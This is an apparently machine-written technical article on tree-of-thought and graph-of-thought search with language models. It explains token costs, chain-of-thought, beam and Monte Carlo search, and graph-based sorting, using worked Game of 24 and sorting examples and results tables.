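# Tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought search in language-model planning: cost and divergence from the objective

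## Chains of reasoning, search trees and goals

Tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought search use a large language model to solve multi-step problems. A controlling program prompts the model for several possible next steps instead of accepting its first solution, then scores the resulting partial solutions and chooses which to extend and which to drop. In a tree, each partial solution extends exactly one earlier one, while in a graph the program can also merge several partial solutions into a new one. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented the tree form under that name and tested it on arithmetic puzzles, small crosswords and creative writing.

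Whether such a search is worth running depends on how much more computation it needs as solutions take more steps, and on how the answer changes when the program follows a score that only estimates the task's objective. The two are connected because a program that tries ten continuations of every partial solution would have ten after one step and ten billion after ten steps, so it must use the score to discard nearly all of them.

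### Language-model calls and tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which has six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!".

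From a sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product in which every token depends on all the tokens before it:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher settings, it draws tokens at random, favoring more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs.

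A model call starts with a prompt and normally ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the system processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In the decode phase, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back into the model to get the next.

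Processing a prompt and generating tokens use hardware very differently. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured the energy each took on two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B. With optimized serving software, a generated token took about 850 times as much energy as a prompt token when the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much at 112,000 tokens. With a standard, unoptimized setup, the ratio was only about 150 to 230, because prompt tokens also took a lot of energy to process.

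Providers charge separately for prompt tokens and generated tokens, but the price gap is far smaller than the energy gap. In October 2026, OpenAI's documentation page for its most capable model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed $10 per million prompt tokens and $50 per million generated tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) gives ratios of five or six between the two prices for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Batching probably explains part of the difference between the energy and price gaps. The processor must read the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, and in the cost model of *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a server that handles many requests together spreads each reading over all of them. Ruf and Detyniecki ran their requests one at a time, so their measurements don't reflect this sharing.

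At Astra's prices, a call with a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply costs 2 cents for the prompt and 1.5 cents for the reply. A search makes many such calls, and each prompt has to repeat the problem and the steps taken so far. OpenAI charges only $1 per million for prompt tokens it can reuse from a cache, so searches cost less when their prompts share a long beginning.

### Chains of thought

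*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when the prompt contains worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, and gave the method its name. In one problem from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model output 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer, but when the example showed the reasoning, it output the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, followed by the correct answer, 9.

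Eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the score of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The benefit appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains. The model did about as well as with no chain at all when it printed a row of dots in place of the steps or gave its reasoning after the answer. Newer reasoning models generate intermediate text before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills these hidden reasoning tokens as output.

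The model starts from a problem x and generates thoughts z₁, z₂, …, z_T before the answer. A thought is a piece of text, from a few words to a paragraph, that counts as one step. The model samples each thought from p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁), so earlier thoughts, including any mistakes in them, influence everything that follows.

The Game of 24 shows how much damage an early mistake can do. A player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each exactly once, to reach 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution runs as follows:

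1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

Suppose the chain opens with 4 + 9 = 13 instead. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24 even if the arithmetic in every later step is also correct. The model would have to start over, but the examples in Yao and colleagues' prompt showed chains of three equations with no restarts.

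In tests on 100 relatively hard games in May 2023, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting solved 4.0% on average. Around 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, or about three words.

### Repeated sampling and self-consistency

An obvious response is repeated sampling, which means drawing many complete answers independently, with no search between steps, in the hope that some start well. If each sample has probability q of being correct, the probability that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.04 and n = 100, this is 98%.

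GPT-4 did much worse than that on the Game of 24, where at least one of 100 chains was correct in only 49% of the games. The average success rate of a single chain was 4%, but it varied widely between games. Some games were fairly easy for the model, while for about half the chance of a correct chain must have been very small. Sampling more chains helps little with those games, because each new chain starts from the same probabilities over first steps.

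Self-consistency uses a majority vote to select an answer from several samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled a set of chains, ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. If five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the method returns 18. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach different answers. With 40 chains per problem, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

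Voting requires answers that a program can match and count, so Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. It also fails when the correct answer is in the minority. On the Game of 24, a vote over 100 chains solved 9.0% of the games, although at least one chain was correct in 49% of them. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that chain. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model gave correct and incorrect chains very similar probabilities.

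*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, the ability to identify the correct samples. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, coverage for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, majority voting and reward models (models that score answers) raised accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best, so nearly all the additional correct answers were not selected.

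Extra attempts help more when a program can check answers automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, when the software's own unit tests were used to select among them. That model dates from 2024, but the distinction has lasted. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that tree search also works best on tasks with a reliable check of the finished answer, such as mathematics and programming.

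### The classical search problem

Repeated sampling treats each chain as a unit that either works or does not, whereas a search treats each step as a separate choice. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began to study problem solving in this second way in the 1950s. They published a report on a general problem-solving program in 1959, and Newell and Simon published the book *Human Problem Solving* in 1972. Yao and colleagues take from them the picture of problem solving as a tree, in which the nodes are partial solutions and the branches are operations that modify them.

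In its standard form, a search problem has these elements:

- A set of states, one of which is the starting point.
- A successor function, which takes a state and returns the states reachable from it in one step.
- A goal test, an exact check of whether a state solves the problem.

The branching factor, k, is the number of successors of a state, and the depth, T, is the number of steps from the start to a solution. If k is constant, the tree has kᵀ states at depth T. A heuristic, usually written h(n), estimates how far a state n is from a goal, so the search can try promising states first.

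The Game of 24 fits this form. A state is the set of numbers still available, counting repeats. The successor function picks two of them and replaces them with their sum, product, one of two differences or one of two quotients. Four numbers form six pairs, so the starting state has up to 36 successors. Each of these has up to 18, and each of those up to 6, which makes at most 3,888 complete sequences. The goal test checks whether the remaining number is 24. An ordinary program can try every sequence in a fraction of a second without a heuristic.

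Most tasks are hard to search exhaustively. Nobody can write down a successor function for the next paragraph of an essay, and for longer problems the tree is too large for any computer to search. A language model can help with both difficulties by acting as a generator and an evaluator. As a generator, it proposes a few next thoughts from a state, which consists of the problem and the thoughts chosen so far. As an evaluator, it serves as the heuristic, estimating how promising a state is. Programmers wrote the heuristics of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from training. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4 to label whether the remaining numbers could reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

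They argue that such labels need only be approximately helpful. How true that is depends on the task. Wei, Zhang and colleagues note that reliable heuristics can reduce the work of a search, but that accurate, general ones remain hard to design for open-ended reasoning.

### Cost, objective and score

The word "cost" has two meanings in this literature. In classical planning it usually refers to the actions in a plan and measures, for example, the length of a route or the money spent on a delivery. The A* algorithm, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, ranks states by the sum g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the actions taken so far and h(n) estimates the cost of the remaining actions. A plan is optimal in this sense if it has the lowest total cost, however long the computer took to find it.

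Cost can also mean the computation that the search uses. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) observes that classical planning often ignores this cost, whereas in systems built on language models the search uses tokens, time and calls to outside tools. Search cost and plan cost can move in opposite directions. A travel planner might spend two dollars on model calls to find a trip fifty dollars cheaper than the one it would have found for two cents. In the Game of 24, only search cost matters, because every solution takes three operations and all solutions cost the same. The distinction blurs when a system explores by acting, for instance by placing and canceling bookings, because the search cost then includes actions that never appear in the final plan.

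The objective is what the task requires, whether or not the search can measure it. The score is the number or label that the evaluator assigns, which the search uses in place of the objective. In the Game of 24, the objective is a valid expression equal to 24, and the goal test can check whether any finished answer meets it. During the search, however, only the score is available. If the evaluator labels the numbers 4, 4 and 10 "impossible", the program may drop a state that is two steps from a solution.

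Creative writing has no exact test, even for a finished text. Yao and colleagues asked for coherent passages and measured coherence by having GPT-4 rate the finished texts from 1 to 10 and having human readers compare them in pairs. A search on such a task can return a passage that scores high but is less coherent than another it could have reached. This is an example of divergence, in which a search prefers or returns states that score well but serve the objective worse than available alternatives.

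## How tree-of-thought search works

In tree-of-thought search, an ordinary program stores the tree, and the language model only responds to prompts about parts of it. Yao and colleagues describe a search by four choices: how much text counts as one thought, how the generator produces candidates, how the evaluator scores states, and in what order the program explores them. They made these choices differently for each of their three tasks and used GPT-4 without extra training.

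### The size of a thought

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good, distinct versions, and large enough for an evaluator to judge whether it helps. A whole book is too large because the model is unlikely to write a coherent one in a single step, while a single token is too small because an evaluator can't judge how an essay is going from a word like "the". Yao and colleagues used one equation per thought in the Game of 24, one word in crosswords and one short plan in creative writing.

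Smaller thoughts let the program catch a mistake sooner but make the tree larger. Wei and colleagues describe the same trade-off in the methods they survey, where finer steps give more flexible guidance and coarser steps give smaller trees but less precise feedback. Some of those methods treat a complete solution as a single node, so each branch is a rewrite of the whole solution.

Thoughts can also vary in size within one tree. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) cites a 2024 system in which a thought may be one reasoning step or the entire rest of the solution. In such a tree, the number of thoughts on a branch does not measure how close the branch is to an answer.

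### Generating candidates

Any text that could come next is a possible successor to a state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token thoughts, nearly all of them gibberish. The generator produces only k thoughts for each state, in one of two ways.

With independent sampling, the program sends the same prompt k times at a temperature above zero. Yao and colleagues used this method for writing plans, which are long enough that two samples are unlikely to be the same. Short thoughts such as equations would often repeat, so for the Game of 24 and crosswords they asked the model for a list of different proposals in one reply. The model generates each entry with the earlier ones in its context, which helps it avoid duplicates.

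Sharon warns that the entries in a list may differ in wording but vary less in substance than independent samples would, because models trained to follow human preferences tend to concentrate on a few highly probable lines of reasoning.

The program can filter candidates before scoring them, rejecting an expression that does not parse or a move that the rules do not include. Some checks also depend on the current state. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the rules allow picking up a block only when no other block is on top of it.

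A classical successor function returns every successor of a state and gives the same result each time, whereas a language model returns a sample of possible next steps, which may differ on the next call. The search can therefore fail even with a perfect evaluator if the model never generates the right step.

### Scoring states

The evaluator can score each state on its own, giving either a number, such as 1 to 10, or a label. For the Game of 24, the prompt asks for a few quick trials and some common sense. The numbers 5, 5 and 14 should be labelled "sure" because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, while 1, 2 and 3 should be labelled "impossible" because they are too small. If neither trials nor common sense settles the question, the label is "maybe". The program then converts the labels into numbers, for example 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". Labels can change from one call to the next,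 so Yao and colleagues sampled three for every state.

Instead of rating each state separately, the program can have the model vote across states. It puts all the candidates into one prompt, has the model choose the most promising, repeats this several times and counts the votes. Yao and colleagues used five votes per step in creative writing, where comparing two plans is easier than rating one. This resembles self-consistency applied to a single step.

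A vote only ranks the candidates that appear in the same prompt. As Sharon notes, it does not score them on a scale shared across prompts, so the program cannot use it to compare states that have different parents. This is not a problem when the program keeps one state at each level, but it means the program cannot apply a fixed threshold to the whole tree.

### Beam search and depth-first search

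Yao and colleagues used two search orders. Breadth-first search with a beam works through the tree one level at a time and keeps the b best states at each level:

```
beam ← [problem]
repeat T times:
    candidates ← []
    for each state in beam:
        generate k thoughts
        add (state + thought) to candidates, for each thought
    score all candidates
    beam ← the b candidates with the highest scores
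return an answer generated from the best state in beam
```

Sharon classifies this as fixed-width best-first expansion without backtracking. The program cannot return to a state it has dropped, even if every state it kept turns out to be a dead end.

Depth-first search follows one branch to the end before it tries another:

```
explore(state, depth):
    if depth = T:
        record an answer generated from state
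        return
    generate k thoughts and sort them, most promising first
    for each thought:
        next ← state + thought
        if score(next) > threshold:
            explore(next, depth + 1)
```

If a state scores at or below the threshold, the program prunes it and every state that would have followed, then tries the next thought from the same parent. When none remain, it backtracks one level further. The threshold is hard to set because an evaluator that scores almost everything highly leaves the program exploring a large tree below a bad first step, while one that is too strict can cut off the only solution. Yao and colleagues used this search order for crosswords, with a limit of 100 steps per puzzle.

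Jieyi Long independently proposed a similar method in the same month, May 2023, and also called it Tree-of-Thought. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) added four components to the model: a module that writes prompts, a checker, a memory of earlier states and a controller. The controller backtracked when the checker found that the current state broke a rule, or when the search had explored more than five children of a state without finding a solution.

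The main difference is that Yao and colleagues had the language model itself evaluate the states, whereas Long used a separate checker (*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, 2024). In Long's experiment, the checker was ordinary code containing the rules of Sudoku.

Long tested the system with GPT-3.5 on ten Sudoku puzzles of each size. It solved all ten of the 3×3 puzzles, nine of the 4×4 and eight of the 5×5. Prompts with worked examples but no search solved about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles. The samples are tiny, and some of the advantage may come from having more attempts, since the search could use up to 100 rounds per puzzle. Long suspected that the simple controller caused the remaining failures. The checker could detect a repeated digit, but the system had no way to check whether a legal board could still be completed.

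### The Game of 24, level by level

The game with 4, 9, 10 and 13 illustrates beam search. The labels below are invented, and the beam holds only two states to keep the example short. Each state gets three labels, each worth 2 points for "sure", 1 for "maybe" or 0 for "impossible".

At the first level, suppose the generator proposes six equations:

| Thought | Numbers left | Labels | Score | Can it reach 24? |
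|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | No |

The program keeps the first two. It drops 3, 4 and 9, although (9 − 3) × 4 = 24. The mistake is harmless because both states it kept can also reach 24. Pruning makes a beam search fail only when it removes every state that could still lead to a solution.

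At the second level, the generator continues from both states:

- From 4, 4 and 10, the thought 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which the evaluator labels "sure". The thought 4 × 4 = 16 leaves 10 and 16, which it labels "impossible".
- From 6, 9 and 13, the thought 13 − 9 = 4 also leaves 4 and 6, again "sure". The thought 13 − 6 = 7 leaves 7 and 9, which is "impossible".

Evaluation is easier at this level because two numbers allow at most six results, which a few lines of arithmetic can check. With three numbers left, there are far more combinations, and the label is closer to a guess. The scores are therefore likely to be least reliable after the first step, by which point most of GPT-4's chains of thought had already gone wrong.

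Both places in the beam now hold the numbers 4 and 6. The program treats them as different states because it defines a state by the sequence of thoughts that led to it. Classical search programs often detect such duplicates and explore only one of them. Sharon considers reliable duplicate detection an open problem for language models, since differently worded texts can describe the same situation.

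At the third level, the generator proposes 4 × 6 = 24. The program then prompts the model to write out the answer, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, which a goal test can check.

### Results with GPT-4

Yao and colleagues tested on 100 games, numbers 901 to 1,000 on a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. Their search was three thoughts deep with a beam width of five.

| Method | Games solved |
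|---|---|
| Chain of thought, average of single attempts | 4.0% |
| Direct answer, average of single attempts | 7.3% |
| Direct answer, rewritten up to 10 times | 27% |
| Tree search, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, b = 5 | 74% |

With 100 games, chance alone could move each tree-search result by nine or ten points in either direction, but both differ from the single-attempt results by much more.

Most of the gain over chain of thought came with a beam of one. This search keeps one state at each level and never backtracks, so it commits to its first step as a chain does, but it chooses that step from several scored candidates. The evaluator may also find a solution during scoring, because it tries out ways to finish the game before it outputs "sure". Widening the beam to five raised the success rate by another 29 percentage points.

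Single attempts use far less computation than a tree search, so they are a weak comparison. The 100 chains per game are a stronger comparison because together they generated slightly more tokens than the search. At least one of those chains was correct in 49% of games, and the search still solved more.

The program also helped the rewriting method by telling GPT-4 when an answer was wrong and asking it to reflect on its mistakes, but the method still solved only 27% of the games. Sharon classifies such methods as iterative repair, in which each step revises a complete solution, and notes that they easily get stuck when the initial solution is fundamentally wrong. In this game, a bad first equation usually makes the rest of the solution useless.

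### Generator or evaluator

Yao and colleagues also ran the search with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, in one or both roles:

| | GPT-4 as evaluator | GPT-3.5 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 as generator** | 74% | 64% |
| **GPT-3.5 as generator** | 31% | 19% |

In Game of 24, replacing the evaluator with a weaker model lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, while replacing the generator lowered it by 43 to 45. "Tree of Thoughts" concluded that generating thoughts was the bottleneck in this game, and suggested saving money by using a cheaper model as the evaluator.

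The conclusion fits how the search works. The search fails if none of the proposals can lead to 24, however good the evaluator is. If one of them can, a beam of five leaves room for scoring errors, because the search keeps the only good state even when the evaluator ranks it fourth.

The result may not carry over to other tasks, because states in the Game of 24 are unusually easy to evaluate. Each state is a short list of numbers, and simple arithmetic settles many cases. The evaluator would probably have mattered more with a narrower beam, in a task where a bad step looks plausible for a long time, or in one with more levels at which the program could drop the solution.

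### How shallow the trees were

The experiments used very small trees. The Game of 24 needs three thoughts. The creative-writing search had one intermediate thought, a plan chosen before the passage. Crosswords were the deepest task, with 5 to 10 thoughts. Long's largest puzzles had 25 cells.

With three thoughts per game, a solution has to survive pruning after the first and second equations. Each additional step in a longer plan adds another round of pruning. Household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation used to test planning, often take 20 to 50 actions, according to Sharon. The 74% result therefore shows that GPT-4 could guide a short search well enough to be useful, but it provides little evidence about plans ten times as long.

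Search also added little on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. A two-step tree search raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 GSM8K math problems, and from 82% to 83% on 100 StrategyQA questions, which call for background knowledge as well as reasoning. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Yao and colleagues recommend tree search only for problems on which chain of thought struggles.

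### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search evaluates each state once and never returns to those it discards. Monte Carlo tree search, first developed for game-playing programs, searches the tree repeatedly and revises its estimates each time. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) applied this search to language models in a method called RAP.

RAP uses one language model in two roles. With one prompt, the model proposes possible actions, such as "pick up the orange block". With another, it serves as a world model, predicting and describing the situation after an action. The program then repeats four phases until it has used up its computing budget.

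1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a state with no children. At each state s, it takes the action a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w·√(ln N(s) / N(c)). Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from that action, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, and N(c) is the number of visits to the child state c that the action leads to. The weight w controls how strongly the program favors children it has rarely visited.
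2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several actions from the selected state and predicts the result of each. These become new children.
3. **Simulation.** The program continues from there to the end of a solution. At every step RAP generates several actions and takes the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that are expensive to compute.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program goes back up the path and updates each Q(s, a) with the rewards that came after that action.

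Suppose a state has had ten visits, and w is 1. Action A has an estimated reward of 0.6 after eight visits, and action B has 0.4 after two. The formula gives 0.6 + √(ln 10 / 8) = 1.14 for A and 0.4 + √(ln 10 / 2) = 1.47 for B, so the program tries B, even though its estimate is lower. If B's estimate is still 0.4 after three more visits, the values become 1.17 for A and 1.12 for B, and the program goes back to A.

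A state with a poor early score therefore gets more chances, but the search needs many more model calls. Wei and colleagues report that searches on mathematics problems typically use 16 to 128 simulations per problem, in trees 8 to 20 levels deep. They think the method suits evaluators that are noisy or can only score finished answers, because it averages over many results.

RAP can base its rewards on the probability that the model assigns to an action, the share of sampled predictions that agree with each other, or the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. In Blocksworld, it combined the action's probability with a count of the goal conditions already met. Hao and colleagues found the action's probability informative near the goal but less reliable further away.

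When the budget runs out, the program must pick one path from the tree. It can follow the highest Q at each level, choose the most visited end state, or return the path from the round with the highest reward. The last of these often worked best for RAP.

On Blocksworld problems that took two, four or six steps, RAP with the open model LLaMA-33B solved 64% on average, while chain of thought with the same model solved almost none. RAP's success rate was also a third higher than that of GPT-4 with chain of thought. The search algorithm may not account for all of the improvement, because ordinary code listed the legal moves in each state and compared the predicted blocks with the goal, which gave RAP information that plain chain of thought does not get.

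*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to agents that act in an environment and receive feedback from it. Its method, LATS, scores each new state as soon as it enters the tree. To improve later decisions, it also adds a reflection phase in which the model comments on its own attempts. LATS sampled five actions at each expansion and stopped when it completed the task or had tried 50 trajectories.

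In RAP and LATS, programmers wrote the rule that controls the search. More recent methods aim to learn it. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a 2025 method that trains a separate network to decide when to expand, branch, backtrack or stop. *TreeFlex*'s own method trains a language-model agent to move around the agent's search tree.

### Place among classical searches

Sharon's classification makes it easier to compare these systems. It asks of each one how it generates successors, how it prunes, what cost it assigns to a path, how it estimates the promise of a state, how it tests for the goal and in what order it searches. The searches described so far differ in several of these respects:

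| Search | Thoughts or actions | Order | Pruning | Check of the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 3 | Beam | Best b at each level | Arithmetic |
| Crosswords | Up to 10 | Depth-first | Score threshold | Comparison by a program |
| RAP on Blocksworld | 2 to 6 | Monte Carlo | No fixed rule | Goal conditions, in a state the model predicted |
| LATS on programming | No fixed number | Monte Carlo | No fixed rule | Software tests |

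The programs compare several partial solutions before extending any of them when solutions are short, but tend to follow one path to an end first when solutions are longer. This makes sense if early scores are poor predictors of distant outcomes, though Sharon's survey covers only about ten systems and she makes no causal claim.

Levin tree search, which Pendurkar and Sharon applied to the Game of 24 and Blocksworld in 2025, expands the state with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the state's depth and π is the probability that the model assigns to the thoughts leading to it. A state at depth 2 with a probability of 0.2 has a value of 10, so the program expands it before a state at depth 1 with a probability of 0.05, whose value is 20. The search goes straight down one path if the model assigns one continuation a much higher probability than the others at every step, and level by level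 if it assigns them all about the same probability.

Tree-of-thought search differs most from classical search in its heuristic. A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Tree-of-thought evaluators usually estimate the chance of success instead, and nothing prevents them from underestimating it. Labeling a solvable state "impossible", for example, amounts to estimating its remaining cost as infinite.

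None of the systems in the survey computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. RAP comes close in Blocksworld, where code counts the goal conditions already met in a state, but the language model predicts that state. Two other methods, ToolChain\* and Q\*, run A\* over language-model reasoning. Their estimates of the remaining cost come from stored plans, a language model's guess or a trained network, so they lack A\*'s guarantee.

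Tree-of-thought search also loses completeness, the guarantee of finding an answer whenever one exists. Unlike a failed exhaustive search, a failed tree-of-thought run on a Game of 24 doesn't prove that the game has no solution, because the generator may have missed a necessary step or the evaluator may have rejected it. Another run on the same game might succeed.

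## How graph-of-thought search works

A tree keeps its branches separate even when they reach the same numbers, as two did in the Game of 24. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a thought have several parents. Besta and colleagues use this to split a problem into parts, solve the parts separately and merge the results. A program could instead use it to store duplicate states only once.

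### Operations on the graph

Each vertex of the graph is a thought, which holds a solution to the problem or to part of it. In a sorting task, for example, it is a list of numbers. An edge from t₁ to t₂ means that the program told the model to use t₁ when it generated t₂. Three operations change the graph:

- **Generation** starts from one thought v and adds k new thoughts, with an edge from v to each of them. Tree search grows its tree in the same way.
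- **Aggregation** takes k existing thoughts, v₁ … v_k, and adds one new thought v⁺, with the edges (v₁, v⁺) … (v_k, v⁺). A tree has no room for this operation, because v⁺ has k parents.
- **Refinement** revises a thought v. It adds no vertex, only a loop (v, v).

In general, an operation turns a graph with vertices V and edges E into one with

V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻ and E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

where V⁺ and E⁺ are the additions and V⁻ and E⁻ the removals. The removals are usually empty, but a user can delete unpromising thoughts to save space in later prompts.

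According to *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, aggregation can combine several thoughts into something better than any of them, or it can assemble the results of separate tasks. Merging three drafts of the same contract is an example of the first use, and merging two sorted halves of a list is an example of the second. The survey's simplest case of assembly is Branch-Solve-Merge, in which the model proposes independent subproblems in response to one prompt, solves them in response to further prompts, and merges the answers in response to a last one.

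### Scores, plan and record

An evaluator scores each thought with a function E(v, G, p), where v is the thought, G is the whole graph so far and p is the language model. The function takes G because some scores compare a thought with others, and p because the evaluator may call the model. A ranking function R(G, p, h) then returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

Before the run, the user writes a plan called the graph of operations. It fixes how many parts to split the problem into, how many attempts to make at each part, and which results to merge in which order. During the run, the program records completed operations and the thoughts they produced, with their scores and validity, in a second structure called the graph reasoning state.

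The plan does not change once the run starts, so the scores only determine which candidates survive each step. If one part of the problem turns out to be hard, the program cannot split it further or return to a candidate it dropped. A plan that keeps only the best attempt at every step resembles a beam search of width one on each part.

### Sorting a list

Besta and colleagues use sorting as their main example. The lists contain the digits 0 to 9 with many repeats, and the models they tested tended to lose count of the repeats once a list was long enough. For a list of 32 digits, the plan has four steps:

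1. Split the list into two halves of 16.
2. Sort each half five times, score the attempts and keep the best.
3. Merge the sorted halves ten times, score the attempts and keep the best.
4. Repair the merged list ten times, score the attempts and keep the best.

The paper prints a complete run of this plan, which took 31 replies from the model:

| Step | Attempts | Fully correct | Errors in the best attempt |
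|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the first half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort the second half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The final list was correct, although the model made mistakes in most of its replies. The merged list was missing only one digit, a 1. Eight of the ten attempts to repair it made it worse, in one case raising the number of errors to ten. Even the successful attempt began by wrongly listing eleven digits as missing. The search succeeded because its evaluator could identify the one attempt that produced a correct list.

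That evaluator is a few lines of ordinary code. For an input a₁ … aₙ and an output b₁ … b_m, the error is X + Y, where

- X is the number of positions at which bᵢ > bᵢ₊₁, so that two neighbors are in the wrong order, and
- Y is the sum, over the digits 0 to 9, of the difference between the number of times the digit occurs in the output and in the input, ignoring the sign.

If the input is 3, 1, 2, 1 and the output is 1, 3, 2, then X is 1 because 3 comes before 2, and Y is 1 because the output is missing one of the two 1s. The error is 2.

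Only the correct answer has an error of zero, because its digits are in order and each occurs the right number of times, so the score also serves as a goal test. Scores above zero are a rougher guide to how close a list is to correct. For example, the list 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 has an error of only 1, the same as a sorted list that lacks one digit. Still, this evaluator is far more reliable than GPT-4's labels in the Game of 24, and it can score parts of the list as well as the whole.

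Few practical tasks offer such a score, and a program that can count digits could also sort them. Code helps even more in two of the other three test tasks, because it compares the model's output with the correct answer. These tasks are set intersection, where the model must find the numbers that two sets share, and keyword counting. Only document merging, which combines overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, relies on the model's judgment for its score. The program asks the model for two ratings from 0 to 10, one for avoiding redundancy and one for retaining information. It does this three times, averages each rating and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

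### Results with GPT-3.5

Besta and colleagues ran each task except document merging on 100 inputs with GPT-3.5. They compared the graph with two trees: one with more branches and fewer levels, and a cheaper one with fewer branches and more levels. For sorting 128 digits, the graph had a median error about 62% lower than the more expensive tree and cost over 31% less to run.

The graph's advantage over the cheaper tree grew with the length of the list. It was negligible for 32 digits, but the graph's median error was about 61% lower for 64 digits and about 69% lower for 128. The graph's cost was similar to this tree's, sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

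The graph also beat a single chain of thought, with a median error about 65% lower for 64 digits, but it cost much more. The comparison is uneven because the chain had one attempt and no help from the scoring code. Besta and colleagues omitted their results for sampling many chains, so the paper does not show how well the same code would have picked the best of many independent attempts for the same money.

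Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, repeated the 128-digit comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 50 test lists. Their tree sorted the whole list several times, kept the best attempt and then tried repeatedly to correct it. Their graph split the list into eight parts of 16 digits, sorted each part, merged neighbors in three rounds and then repaired the result.

| | Tree | Graph |
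|---|---|---|
| Mean number of mistakes | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| Cost per list | 15.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Time, one call after another | 452 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Time, with parallel calls | 39 seconds | 30 seconds |

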